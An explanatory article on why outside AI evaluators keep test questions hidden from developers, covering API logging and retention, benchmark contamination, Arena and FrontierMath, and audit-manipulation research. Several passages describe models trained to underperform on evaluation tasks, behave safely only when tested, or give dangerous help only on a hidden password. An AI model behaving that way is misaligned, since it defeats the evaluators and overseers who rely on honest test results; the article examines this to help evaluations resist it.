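# Keeping evaluators' test questions confidential from the AI developer being tested

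## Why would an evaluator hide its test questions from the developer?

An AI evaluation tests what a trained model can do or how it behaves. The company that built the model (the developer) runs many of these tests itself. Outside evaluators, including nonprofits, university groups, firms that sell testing, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, run others. The evaluator sends the model test questions, also called prompts, and scores the answers. Some questions are like those on a school exam. In others, the evaluator asks for help with a cyberattack or a nerve agent to find out whether the model would give it.

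Whether the developer can see the questions depends on where the model runs. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so an evaluator can download them and run the test privately on its own machines. Developers of the strongest commercial models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and give outsiders access through an API, which accepts questions over the internet and returns the model's answers. An evaluator testing one of these models therefore sends its questions to the developer. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an announcement from OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, describes a choice in which either the company sends out its model and may lose its intellectual property, or the evaluator sends in its prompts and may disclose "the test" to the "tested".

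Developers also accept this point. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare the problem to a student seeing the questions before a high-stakes exam, after which a perfect score means little.

### One question's path through an API

Suppose a biosecurity evaluator wants to know whether a model can spot the mistake in a laboratory protocol for growing a virus. The evaluator's program sends the question in a web request, along with a key that identifies the evaluator's account. It encrypts the request with TLS, the protocol that also protects online banking. TLS hides the question from anyone between the evaluator and the developer, but the developer decrypts the request and can read it.

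A server there decrypts the request. According to its API documentation, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare for this step at some regional addresses, so the first machine to hold the question in readable form may not belong to the developer. Automated safety classifiers then check the text for signs of dangerous use. OpenAI runs these checks on each interaction even for customers with zero data retention, a promise to store nothing after answering, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The model then works out its answer, and the graphics chips may keep some of the intermediate numbers, encrypted, for up to 24 hours in case a similar prompt arrives.

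When a model answers an evaluator's question, a copy of the exchange usually goes into a log. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. These logs can include the prompt, the response and the classifiers' verdicts. Some features that an evaluator would naturally use store more. OpenAI's API endpoints for running evaluations and for sending requests in large batches both keep content until the customer deletes it, and neither qualifies for zero data retention.

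The developer's staff may then read the logged questions. Since June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has kept all prompts to its most capable models for 30 days, including those from customers who previously had zero retention. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled path, and a tamper-proof log records every access. A flag from the automated classifiers can trigger a review, and the virus question is the kind of text those classifiers are meant to catch. The questions an evaluator most wants to hide are therefore the most likely to be read by a person. They are also kept longest, because Anthropic retains inputs and outputs for up to two years when its classifiers flag a chat as violating its usage policy, and the classifiers'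 scores for up to seven.

Finally, the test questions could end up in a training dataset. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* repeats the commitment for its business products. However, a version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, apparently written for individual users and not for API customers, allowed the company to use flagged conversations to train models for its trust and safety team. The model under test would not be trained on the virus question that way, but the filter in front of it could be, and an evaluator who came back to test the filter would get a result that made it look better than it is.

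### How a question, once seen, spoils the test

A developer can game a test without seeing any of the questions if it knows how the test is scored. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of a developer who learns which measure the evaluator will use. If the evaluator counts only the share of harmful requests that a filter catches, the developer can raise the score by making the filter block nearly everything, which makes it worse for anyone with a harmless request. An evaluator may therefore have reason to hide its scoring method as well as its prompts.

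A developer that has the test questions can adjust instructions, filters or training until the model's answers to them improve. The questions can also enter the training data, which evaluators call contamination, and the model's score then overstates its ability. This can happen by accident, for example when logs are included in a training set, or when someone pastes a few memorable prompts into an internal test suite that later feeds a training run. Keeping the questions secret on the API does not remove every route to contamination. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for a sealed exam for language models, lists overlap with existing web text as a risk even for newly written tasks. It also lists leaks from the organisers' own side as a threat, so it would restrict access to the sealed tasks to a small committee under conflict-of-interest rules.

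Deliberate training is worse because it can raise or lower scores, and developers want high scores on coding tests and low scores on tests of weapons capabilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could train a model to underperform on the specific evaluation tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks. An evaluator would take either result as a sign that the model is safe.

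A developer can also usually tell which traffic comes from an evaluator by the account key, the timing and the contract, and can treat it differently, for instance by sending it to a more cautious version of the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official test from signs such as steering-wheel position and barometric pressure, and changed how the emission controls worked. Volkswagen needed that software because other people had the cars, but an AI developer keeps control of the system throughout and generally knows about every test. Hiding the text of the questions doesn't prevent this different treatment if the evaluator still runs its tests under its own name.

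### Questions that are dangerous or valuable in themselves

Some test questions could do harm beyond a misleading score, even if no developer ever trained on them. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain facts useful to someone building one, and a government may draw the questions from classified material. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, point to datasets that governments keep secret for national-security reasons. A promise not to train on such data is not enough, because a thief or an unauthorised employee could read a copy left in a log. An evaluator with such a dataset may prefer not to run the test at all.

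Beers and Toner add a commercial reason, which is that auditing would be easier to run as a business if private auditors could keep their prompts as intellectual property. Another reason is that some test sets contain private material. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate phone and computer screens, has a hidden portion that includes private screenshots. To get a score on it, an API operator must agree to keep only the brief logs needed for operation, and not to train on, mine or manually inspect the data. Under the benchmark's rules, the evaluation should not take place if the operator cannot adequately guarantee this.

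Withholding questions limits what evaluators can learn about a model. François Chollet's ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a fully private test set and a "semi-private" one for models behind commercial APIs. Bucknall and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private set, because ARC-AGI's organisers did not want to expose the fully private one.

### Careless, curious and cheating developers

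A protection can work well against one sort of developer and do nothing about another, so it helps to separate the sorts.

A careless developer may sincerely promise not to use the questions, but they can still leak through a log that nobody excluded or a dataset that nobody checked. Deleting the questions promptly, or agreeing by contract to store nothing, removes most of this danger, because the developer is trying to comply and only needs a system that makes compliance easy. However, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) warns that contracts and zero-logging systems could still fail to prevent inadvertent leaks.

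A curious developer runs the right model and reports its true answers, but also reads the test questions in the log to learn what the government's testers are worried about that year, perhaps to prepare for the next round. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator must then rely on a developer that has a reason to break the contract, and has no way to detect a breach. The evaluator can make reading the questions impossible or very hard by running the model elsewhere, or by using hardware or encryption that keeps the questions unreadable to the machine's owner.

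The cheating developer acts on what it learns, and may also falsify the test. Trask and colleagues describe two ways in which whoever owns the computers can betray whoever uses them. The owner can look at the data, which breaks privacy, or it can run a different program from the one requested and send back false results, which breaks what they call veracity. A developer that is only curious breaks privacy, but one that cheats can break both. An evaluator who has hidden every question perfectly may therefore still be grading the wrong model. They also need evidence of what ran, such as the signed hardware reports that come with enclaves, which are encrypted compartments inside a processor.

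A company may have scrupulous lawyers and a disorganized data pipeline. Google DeepMind's Isaac and colleagues maintain that zero-logging protocols and strict contracts have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential. That may well be true, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify it. This doubt also hurts honest developers, because a developer that never looked at the questions cannot prove it, and people will trust its good score slightly less, just as they would a cheating developer's.

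### Input privacy and output privacy

The vocabulary for these protections comes largely from *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020). The term "structured transparency" covers any system that enforces rules, fixed beforehand, about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. One example in the paper is a bomb-sniffing dog, which reports that a bag is safe and reveals nothing else about its contents. An evaluator would similarly like a test to reveal only a score.

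Input privacy means that one party can process information without learning what it is, as a postal service delivers a sealed letter without reading it. In an AI test, the developer's computers would answer a question without the developer learning what it was. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes this as processing information without "interpretable access" to it. The developer's chips still have to do computations on the question, but the developer can't read it.

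Output privacy holds when whoever receives a result cannot work out the inputs from it. Hiding the inputs during the test does not ensure this, because the recipient still reads the output. Whoever releases the output has to leave out anything that would let the recipient deduce what should stay secret. For example, an evaluator with perfect input privacy can still reveal its questions by publishing a few of the model's answers, because a long answer often restates what was asked.

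The same framework has three further parts. Input verification establishes that information comes from its stated source, and output verification establishes that the promised computation was performed. Flow governance determines who can change the rules. Privacy makes both kinds of verification harder because each side can check less when the other hides more, as the example of the cheating developer shows.

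An ordinary API test offers no input privacy. It is what the 2020 paper calls a service-provider flow, in which someone must see the data to compute on it. It is also subject to what the paper calls the "copy problem", meaning that once information is shared, the recipient faces no technical limit on reusing it, only the threat of legal or social penalties. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography and secure hardware can in theory remove the need for the provider to see anything.

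### The mutual privacy problem

Developers have secrets too, and Bucknall and colleagues use set notation to describe how the two sides' interests conflict. The developer, M, knows I_M, and the evaluator, E, knows I_E. Each has a private set, P_M or P_E, that it wants to keep from the other. R_E is the part of I_M that the evaluator needs, and R_M is the part of I_E that the developer asks for.

A privacy problem exists if the evaluator needs information the developer wants to hide (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty), or if the developer needs information the evaluator wants to hide (P_E ∩ R_M is not empty). If both are true, the problem is mutual. The paper's verbal description of P_M ∩ R_E swaps the two parties, but the symbols are clear. "Information" here includes access to the model and assurances, such as the assurance that a private test set has stayed private.

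| | Wants to keep private | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights; architecture; training methods and data; exact model version; sampling procedures; details of safeguards | Assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds; assurance that the evaluator's security is good |
| Evaluator | Test questions; methods and metrics | The model's exact version; a version without safeguards; datasets; output probabilities; model internals; some architectural and training details |

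An evaluator who wants access to the model's internals needs the very thing the developer is hiding, but the developer does not strictly need to see the evaluator's questions. It needs to know that the evaluator is not, for example, using a model without safeguards for something outside the agreement, and reading the traffic is the easiest way to find out. If the developer could get that assurance another way, the conflict over the questions would mostly go away.

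Bucknall and colleagues also consider a more direct argument for letting developers see the tests, which is that developers know their own models best and could help. After ARC, the group now called METR, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic read the final report and concluded that it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour had it known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can give evaluators more access to the model and more information about it, and still let them design the test alone, though evaluators will then have to rediscover some things the developer already knows. That seems right where the evaluator is competent and has time. A small team with two weeks before a release might reasonably prefer the help.

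The paper finds that nearly all existing proposals for secure evaluation protect the developer. One lets evaluators run varied audits on a hidden model, but the model's owner must view and approve all the audit code. Two others use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, and both assume that the owner can see the whole audit. A fourth offers outsiders deeper access on condition that the model never leaves the developer's servers, so the evaluator's questions must still be sent there. An early trial with enclaves was a partial exception, but it let the evaluator see the model's architecture.

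Bucknall and colleagues attribute evaluators' poor privacy in practice to bargaining power. When they wrote, outside testing depended on voluntary agreements, so a developer who disliked an evaluator's terms could refuse the test. They add that a badly drafted legal requirement might reverse the imbalance and leave the models poorly protected instead. The pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 hid the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluators, but it too went ahead because Google agreed to it.

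## What does a developer gain from seeing the questions?

A small leak can raise a test score by more than chance typically would. Suppose an evaluator has 400 questions, and the model could answer 40% of them correctly without having seen them. Forty of the questions leak into the developer's training data, and the model gets 95% of those right. It answers 38 of the 40 leaked questions and 144 of the other 360 correctly, for a score of 182 out of 400, or 45.5%. The standard error, the typical size of the score's random error, is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points. The score is 5.5 points too high, just over two standard errors, so an evaluator applying the usual statistical test would wrongly reject the true figure of 40%.

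A leak inflates the score by the leaked share of questions multiplied by the gap between the model's accuracy on leaked questions and on the rest, here 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.40), or 5.5 percentage points. A weak model therefore gains more from a leak than a strong one. At a true accuracy of 90%, the same leak would add half a point.

A developer that wants a low score, for example on a test of weapons knowledge, gains less from a partial leak. If it trains the model to fail all forty leaked questions, the score falls only from 40% to 36%. To get below 20%, it would have to train the model to fail more than half the set. This limit doesn't apply when the test runs through the developer's own API, because the developer then sees every question.

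### Memorised answers

The 95% in the example is realistic if the model has seen the questions often enough. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small language models from scratch and mixed copies of a public test into the training text. The test was MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million weights, and the number of copies ranged from zero to 3,162. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as well as those trained without any. At around a hundred copies, their scores jumped to the ceiling. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

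A hundred copies of the MATH test would be about 2% of the largest model's training text, which was roughly 6.9 billion tokens (word fragments). A forgotten log file would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's training text, so one accidental leak at this stage might barely change the score. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that extra training on fresh text weakened the effect. But commercial models are much larger than these, and almost all the models that had seen the test once predicted its solutions better than the researchers estimated any amount of training without the test would allow. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on extending a fitted curve to infinite computing power.

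When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the contaminated models' scores fell back to those of clean models, so they had not become better at mathematics. The gains also shrank when the models chose their words more randomly. Heavily contaminated models scored up to 40 times lower at the standard random setting than when they always picked the most likely next word. An evaluator who suspects a leak could therefore reword some questions and see if the score drops. This would catch a model that had memorised the text, though a developer could train on reworded versions too.

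Much less exposure to the test questions is enough to raise scores in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples after the main one. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with published weights, fine-tuned on different sets of examples. One version saw 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another saw 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks, 13,735 examples in total, and averaged 53.3%. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples had a higher average, 61.2%, but the contaminated model scored higher on two of the six benchmarks with about a hundredth of the data. *DyePack* (2025), which presents a method for planting marked items in a test to reveal later training on it, found inflated scores after a single pass through the test data.

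Training on leaked test questions can raise a model's scores without noticeably changing its other behaviour. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025), intensive training on test items raised accuracy by 2 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark, but hardly changed how well the models predicted ordinary instruction-following text. An evaluator who checked only that the model still worked normally would find no sign of a leak.

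All of these researchers contaminated models on purpose, using benchmarks they could download. It is harder to establish how often developers do this. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 31 models with open weights. They tested whether each model predicted the original text of two public mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, better than paraphrases written by ChatGPT. A model that predicts the original much better has probably been trained on it. About half of the models showed signs of training on the benchmarks' training questions, which the benchmarks' creators publish for that purpose.

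The evidence that models saw actual test questions is thinner than citations of this result sometimes suggest. Trask and colleagues, for instance, call the result strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of the 31 models. The clearest example involving test questions is a small model, Qwen-1.8B, which correctly completed every sampled five-token stretch in 25 of the 5,000 MATH test problems. Xu and colleagues note that their comparison can't distinguish a model that saw both the training and test questions from one that saw neither, so the true number of models that saw test questions could be higher.

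### Practising on similar questions

A developer can also gain from old questions if the evaluator's next ones resemble them. The best-known evidence comes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a website where visitors type a question, compare answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had unusual data and an interest in the result.

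A developer that serves its own model to Arena through an API receives every prompt visitors send to that model. Cohere had collected 567,319 such entries. Some prompts recur: 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. To measure how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-weight model three times, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They then compared each version's answers to ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o as the judge. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% version won 42.7%, and the 70% version won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data improved the model's answers to Arena prompts but not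 its general knowledge.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a model, so the result did not show that a developer could gain as much in the live ranking, where people vote. That is a fair objection to the headline figure of a 112% gain. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results had a reported 98.6% correlation with the live ranking, but that correlation was measured on models that had not trained specifically for the test, and it might weaken for models that had. The result still matters for an evaluator who writes a new private test set each year in the same style, because a developer that kept last year's questions could prepare for this year's without seeing any of them.

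Singh and colleagues also found that developers could test many private versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best. They counted 27 versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's separate ranking for image questions. The count is approximate because they identified the versions mostly by asking each anonymous model who had trained it. A developer needs only the scores to pick the luckiest or best-suited version, so hiding the questions would not prevent this.

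How much a developer gains from testing many versions is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated testing 20 versions and got a best score about 50 points higher than a single entry would get. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily, and put the bias at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, fading as new votes arrive. The two sides are partly measuring different things. If the versions are identical, the best score is luck and more votes remove the gain, but if they differ, some of the gain stays. Arena sees that lasting gain as developers finding their best model. The flat MMLU scores give some reason to doubt that the best model on Arena is also the best elsewhere.

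None of this broke a promise. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, Arena gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models "to help them improve their models". A confidential test of dangerous capabilities isn't meant to help developers improve their models, but the evaluator's questions reach the developer in much the same way.

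A developer may sometimes benefit just from knowing what kind of puzzle to expect. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, up from a previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that, unlike Anthropic's earlier models, Opus 5 came after the benchmark's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be chance, and the organisation that runs the benchmark credits the improvement to better reasoning. Anthropic has not explained the improvement, and nobody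 has shown that it trained the model on the actual tasks. Ning could make his comparison only because he had a private test as well as the public one.

### FrontierMath, a private test that OpenAI owned

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch AI did not publish the problems, and many people, including some of the mathematicians who wrote them, assumed that no AI company could see them. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, far above earlier models. At about the same time, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

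Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could read them and their solutions. The exception was a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising, which OpenAI would also own but would receive without the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the commissioned problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly, which it got only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI admitted that it should have told contributors more, since the agreement had never stopped it from telling them that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

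An Epoch AI staff member said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI responded that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he personally believed the o3 score but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch AI had run its own test on problems OpenAI had not seen. Nothing in Epoch AI's account contradicts OpenAI, but OpenAI had no practical way to prove its claim to critics, who could not check it themselves.

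A developer that promises not to train on the test problems can still use them as a validation set, running each experimental version of a model on the test and keeping the changes that raise the score. In a LessWrong discussion, *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, one participant called FrontierMath a "golden opportunity" for this purpose. Another doubted that it helped much, because OpenAI could make a validation set from its own data or hire mathematicians to write one. The second participant seems right about how fast OpenAI could improve its models. But the FrontierMath score may still be unfair, because a developer that picks model versions by their score on a test will tend to get a flattering result on that test, even if it could have used a different validation set.

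Withholding only the solutions gives partial protection. OpenAI couldn't train on Epoch AI's answers to the 50 problems or use them for automatic grading, but it could still study the problems and have its own mathematicians solve them.

### Has a developer trained on an evaluator's confidential traffic?

None of the works cited here documents a developer training a model on confidential questions that an outside evaluator sent through its API. Trask and colleagues, who built a system to prevent this, would have had good reason to mention such a case. Instead they cite studies by Singh, Xu and Schaeffer and their colleagues. The Xu and Schaeffer studies used public benchmarks, and Singh and colleagues studied a site that shares its data with developers by policy. FrontierMath was private, but OpenAI had access by contract.

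The evidence shows that models score better on test questions they have trained on, that developers sometimes tune their models to public tests, and that one developer had access to a supposedly private test. It does not show that developers have abused the confidential traffic of, for example, a government institute. One could reasonably consider deliberate abuse by a large company fairly unlikely, since many employees would have to keep quiet about it.

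The lack of a known case is weak evidence, though, because outsiders would have trouble spotting one. Xu and colleagues' most sensitive measure requires the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which commercial APIs often withhold. Their other measure checks whether the model can complete the exact text of a question. It works through an API, but the evaluator has to send the secret question again, and it would miss a model that had practised on reworded versions. If the leak was accidental, the developer might not know about it either.

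### Behaving well only on the test

A developer that knows the questions can do well on the test without training the model on them. It can keep a list, arrange for a careful answer whenever a listed question arrives, and let the model behave as before on everything else. Keeping the questions hidden prevents this, and a short calculation shows how many hidden questions an evaluator needs.

Suppose the model misbehaves on a fraction q of the inputs people might send it, and the evaluator draws m hidden questions at random from those inputs. Each question misses the misbehaviour with probability 1 − q, so the evaluator sees at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. With q = 1% and m = 300, this is about 95%. For rarer misbehaviour, the evaluator needs roughly 3/q questions to keep the same 95% chance.

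| Share of inputs on which the model misbehaves | 30 hidden questions | 300 hidden questions | 3,000 hidden questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Only questions the developer doesn't know count towards m. If an evaluator reuses all 300 questions from last year and the developer kept them, the chance of detection is zero, however badly the model behaves elsewhere. If the evaluator replaces 30 of them, the chance is the same as for a 30-question test, which is 26% when q is 1%, even though the published report would still describe a 300-question test.

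The formula also assumes that the evaluator recognises misbehaviour whenever it sees it, and that the questions resemble the inputs on which the model misbehaves. If the model gives dangerous help only when a message contains a particular password, the evaluator will almost never send that password by chance, so q is practically zero for this test and asking more questions doesn't help. The formula further assumes that the developer can't recognise the evaluator by other means, such as the account it uses.

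Researchers have studied this kind of cheating mostly in fairness audits, in which an auditor queries a company's system to check, for example, whether it approves men and women for loans at the same rate. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows that if the auditor can reach the system only through one interface that the company provides, no test can expose a company whose altered answers meet the fairness threshold. In the proof, the company knows the auditor's questions and the quantity the auditor will compute from the answers. It returns its real answers if they pass, and otherwise changes enough of them to pass. The auditor sees passing answers in both cases and has no other answers to compare them with.

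The company may need to change only a few answers to pass. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes an audit with 400 questions, half about each of two groups. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so a company whose gap between the groups is one point over the limit has to change two answers. The auditor can include canaries, which are questions whose true answers it already has from another source, such as paid workers or the company's public service. The chance of catching the company follows the same formula as before, with q as the share of altered answers and m as the number of canaries. Two altered answers in 400 make q half a percent, so with 50 canaries the auditor would catch the company only about 22% of the time.

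Other remedies also depend on information the company can't control. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) assumes that the company must give the same answer each time it is sent the same question. The auditor keeps asking questions until all the models that the company could plausibly be running, and that match its answers so far, would give nearly the same value for the quantity under audit. This works best when there are few plausible models. A large language model can learn to give almost any set of answers, so agreement on a few hundred questions rules out little. Many language models also answer the same question differently each time, which violates the paper's assumption.

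*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers the worst case, in which the company receives all the questions at once and recognises every one as part of the audit. The auditor relies on knowing in advance roughly what honest answers would look like, and treats answers far from that as a sign of manipulation. An AI evaluator may know roughly what to expect of a model's arithmetic, perhaps from the same developer's earlier models. It will usually have a weaker idea of how often an honest model would help with a cyberattack, which is often what it is trying to find out.

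The simplest way for an AI evaluator to check whether testers and customers get the same model is to send the same questions from an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. But if the questions are secret, this exposes them a second time, and any difference may be legitimate, since the developer may have good reasons to give customers a more restricted version. The evaluator could instead send a separate batch of questions from the customer account and compare average scores, but this requires writing more questions and adds random error to the comparison.

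All these defences assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company whose auditor colludes with it by reporting false results. Cryptographic proofs can show that the auditor did the calculation correctly, but not that the numbers going into it were the model's real answers. The paper proposes having several auditors report over many rounds, so that the honest ones can check each new report against earlier ones.

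## Can contracts and rules stop a developer from storing the questions?

The simplest way for an evaluator to protect its questions is to get the developer to promise not to keep them. Under this promise, called zero data retention (ZDR), the developer leaves the evaluator's text out of its logs, which OpenAI, for example, normally keeps for up to 30 days.

Zero data retention (ZDR) helps most when a developer might store the questions through carelessness. If the developer wants the questions, the evaluator can rely only on the developer's assurance that nobody copies them while the system processes them.

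### Who gets zero data retention, and what it covers

A customer has to ask for ZDR, and the developer decides whether to grant it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers apply through the sales team, and the company enables ZDR separately for each organisation. An evaluator that sets up a second organisation under the same account has to ask again to get ZDR there. OpenAI offers ZDR to API customers it considers eligible and reserves the right to exclude particular models from ZDR for particular customers.

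OpenAI has a weaker alternative to zero data retention (ZDR) called Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customers' text out of the abuse-monitoring logs but leaves every API feature working. ZDR also keeps text out of those logs, and it overrides the setting that tells OpenAI to save a response, so a programmer who leaves that setting on by mistake doesn't create a stored copy.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic leaves some features out of ZDR, and an evaluator could easily use one without noticing. The API accepts such a request, and Anthropic treats it as the customer's choice to step outside ZDR. Under Anthropic's separate arrangement for health data, the API rejects almost any request that uses a feature the arrangement doesn't cover.

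| What an evaluator with ZDR uses | What Anthropic stores |
|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Nothing after it returns the answer |
| Prompt caching, which saves reprocessing repeated text | Intermediate numbers and hashes, in memory only, until the cache expires |
| Structured outputs, which force answers into a set format | The definition of the format, for up to 24 hours after its last use |
| Batch processing, for sending many requests at once | The batch, for 29 days |
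| Code execution on Anthropic's machines | Data from the session, for up to 30 days |
| Uploaded files | The files, until they expire or the customer deletes them |
| Managed Agents, a service that runs AI agents for the customer | Transcripts, until the customer deletes them |

Several of these features suit evaluations well. Batch processing is the obvious way to send a few thousand test questions. Testing whether a model can break into a computer system requires giving it somewhere to run programs, and Anthropic's hosted environment is the easy choice. To stay within ZDR, the evaluator has to send the questions individually and run the model's programs on its own machines.

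Evaluators can also leave copies behind by accident. ZDR doesn't cover Anthropic's Console, a website where customers can try prompts by hand, so the agreement doesn't protect any questions an evaluator's employee tests there. If an evaluator uses structured outputs and writes a multiple-choice question's answer options into the format definition, Anthropic keeps those options for up to a day. For the same reason, Anthropic warns its health customers not to put patient information in these definitions.

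The evaluator also has to check whose servers it is using. Anthropic's terms don't govern Claude models on Amazon Bedrock or on the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service. On those services, the cloud company handles the data under its own retention rules, and the evaluator needs a separate agreement with it.

### What the developer keeps anyway

Anthropic keeps flagged text for two years even under zero data retention (ZDR), so it may still store a biosecurity evaluator's most sensitive questions. Because the flag can apply to a whole session, one alarming question could also cause the harmless ones around it to be stored.

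Developers sometimes switch off safety filters for outside testers so that the filters don't block the answers under study. That might reduce the number of flags, but the classifier that flags text for retention may be a separate system, so an evaluator would have to ask about both.

OpenAI describes a narrower exception to ZDR. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged as possible examples for staff to review. This will rarely affect an evaluator whose questions are text.

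Courts can also force a company to keep data it had promised to delete. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI said the order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it had stored nothing of theirs to preserve. The order did cover ordinary API customers, so OpenAI's usual promise to delete their data within 30 days protected them less than a promise not to store it would have. OpenAI couldn't resume that deletion until the obligation ended that autumn.

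Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models overrides zero data retention (ZDR) unless the company expressly authorises an exception, so an evaluator has to negotiate one for the models it most needs to test.

### What developers promise outside testers

Outside testers often get better terms than ordinary customers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares what eight AI companies had published, or had told the nonprofit in a survey, about outside safety testing before release.

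| Company | What it says about testers' inputs and outputs |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside evaluations use API access with ZDR |
| OpenAI | ZDR on request, if technically feasible before release |
| Google DeepMind | Neither logged nor retained, though testers share prompts and responses where both sides agree |
| xAI | Neither logged nor retained |
| Z.ai | Neither logged nor retained |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No information |

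These are the companies' own descriptions. The entries for Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai contain the same sentence about not logging or retaining data, which suggests they chose the same survey answer and didn't describe their systems in detail.

OpenAI's condition about technical feasibility matters because an unreleased model may run on temporary systems that OpenAI's engineers haven't yet set up for ZDR, and testing before release is when a government or nonprofit can most influence the decision to release. The Future of Life Institute names nine outside testers for OpenAI's GPT-5, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, but doesn't record which asked for ZDR or got it. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says only that it provided ZDR "where needed".

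A developer that stores nothing during a test can still receive the questions afterward. Google DeepMind's staff received the outside testers' analyses, raw data and evaluation materials for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then rated how harmful the model's outputs were. Sharing these materials is a sensible way to find and fix problems, but the evaluator can't treat those questions as secret in the next round. The evaluator could instead share a few examples and keep the rest confidential.

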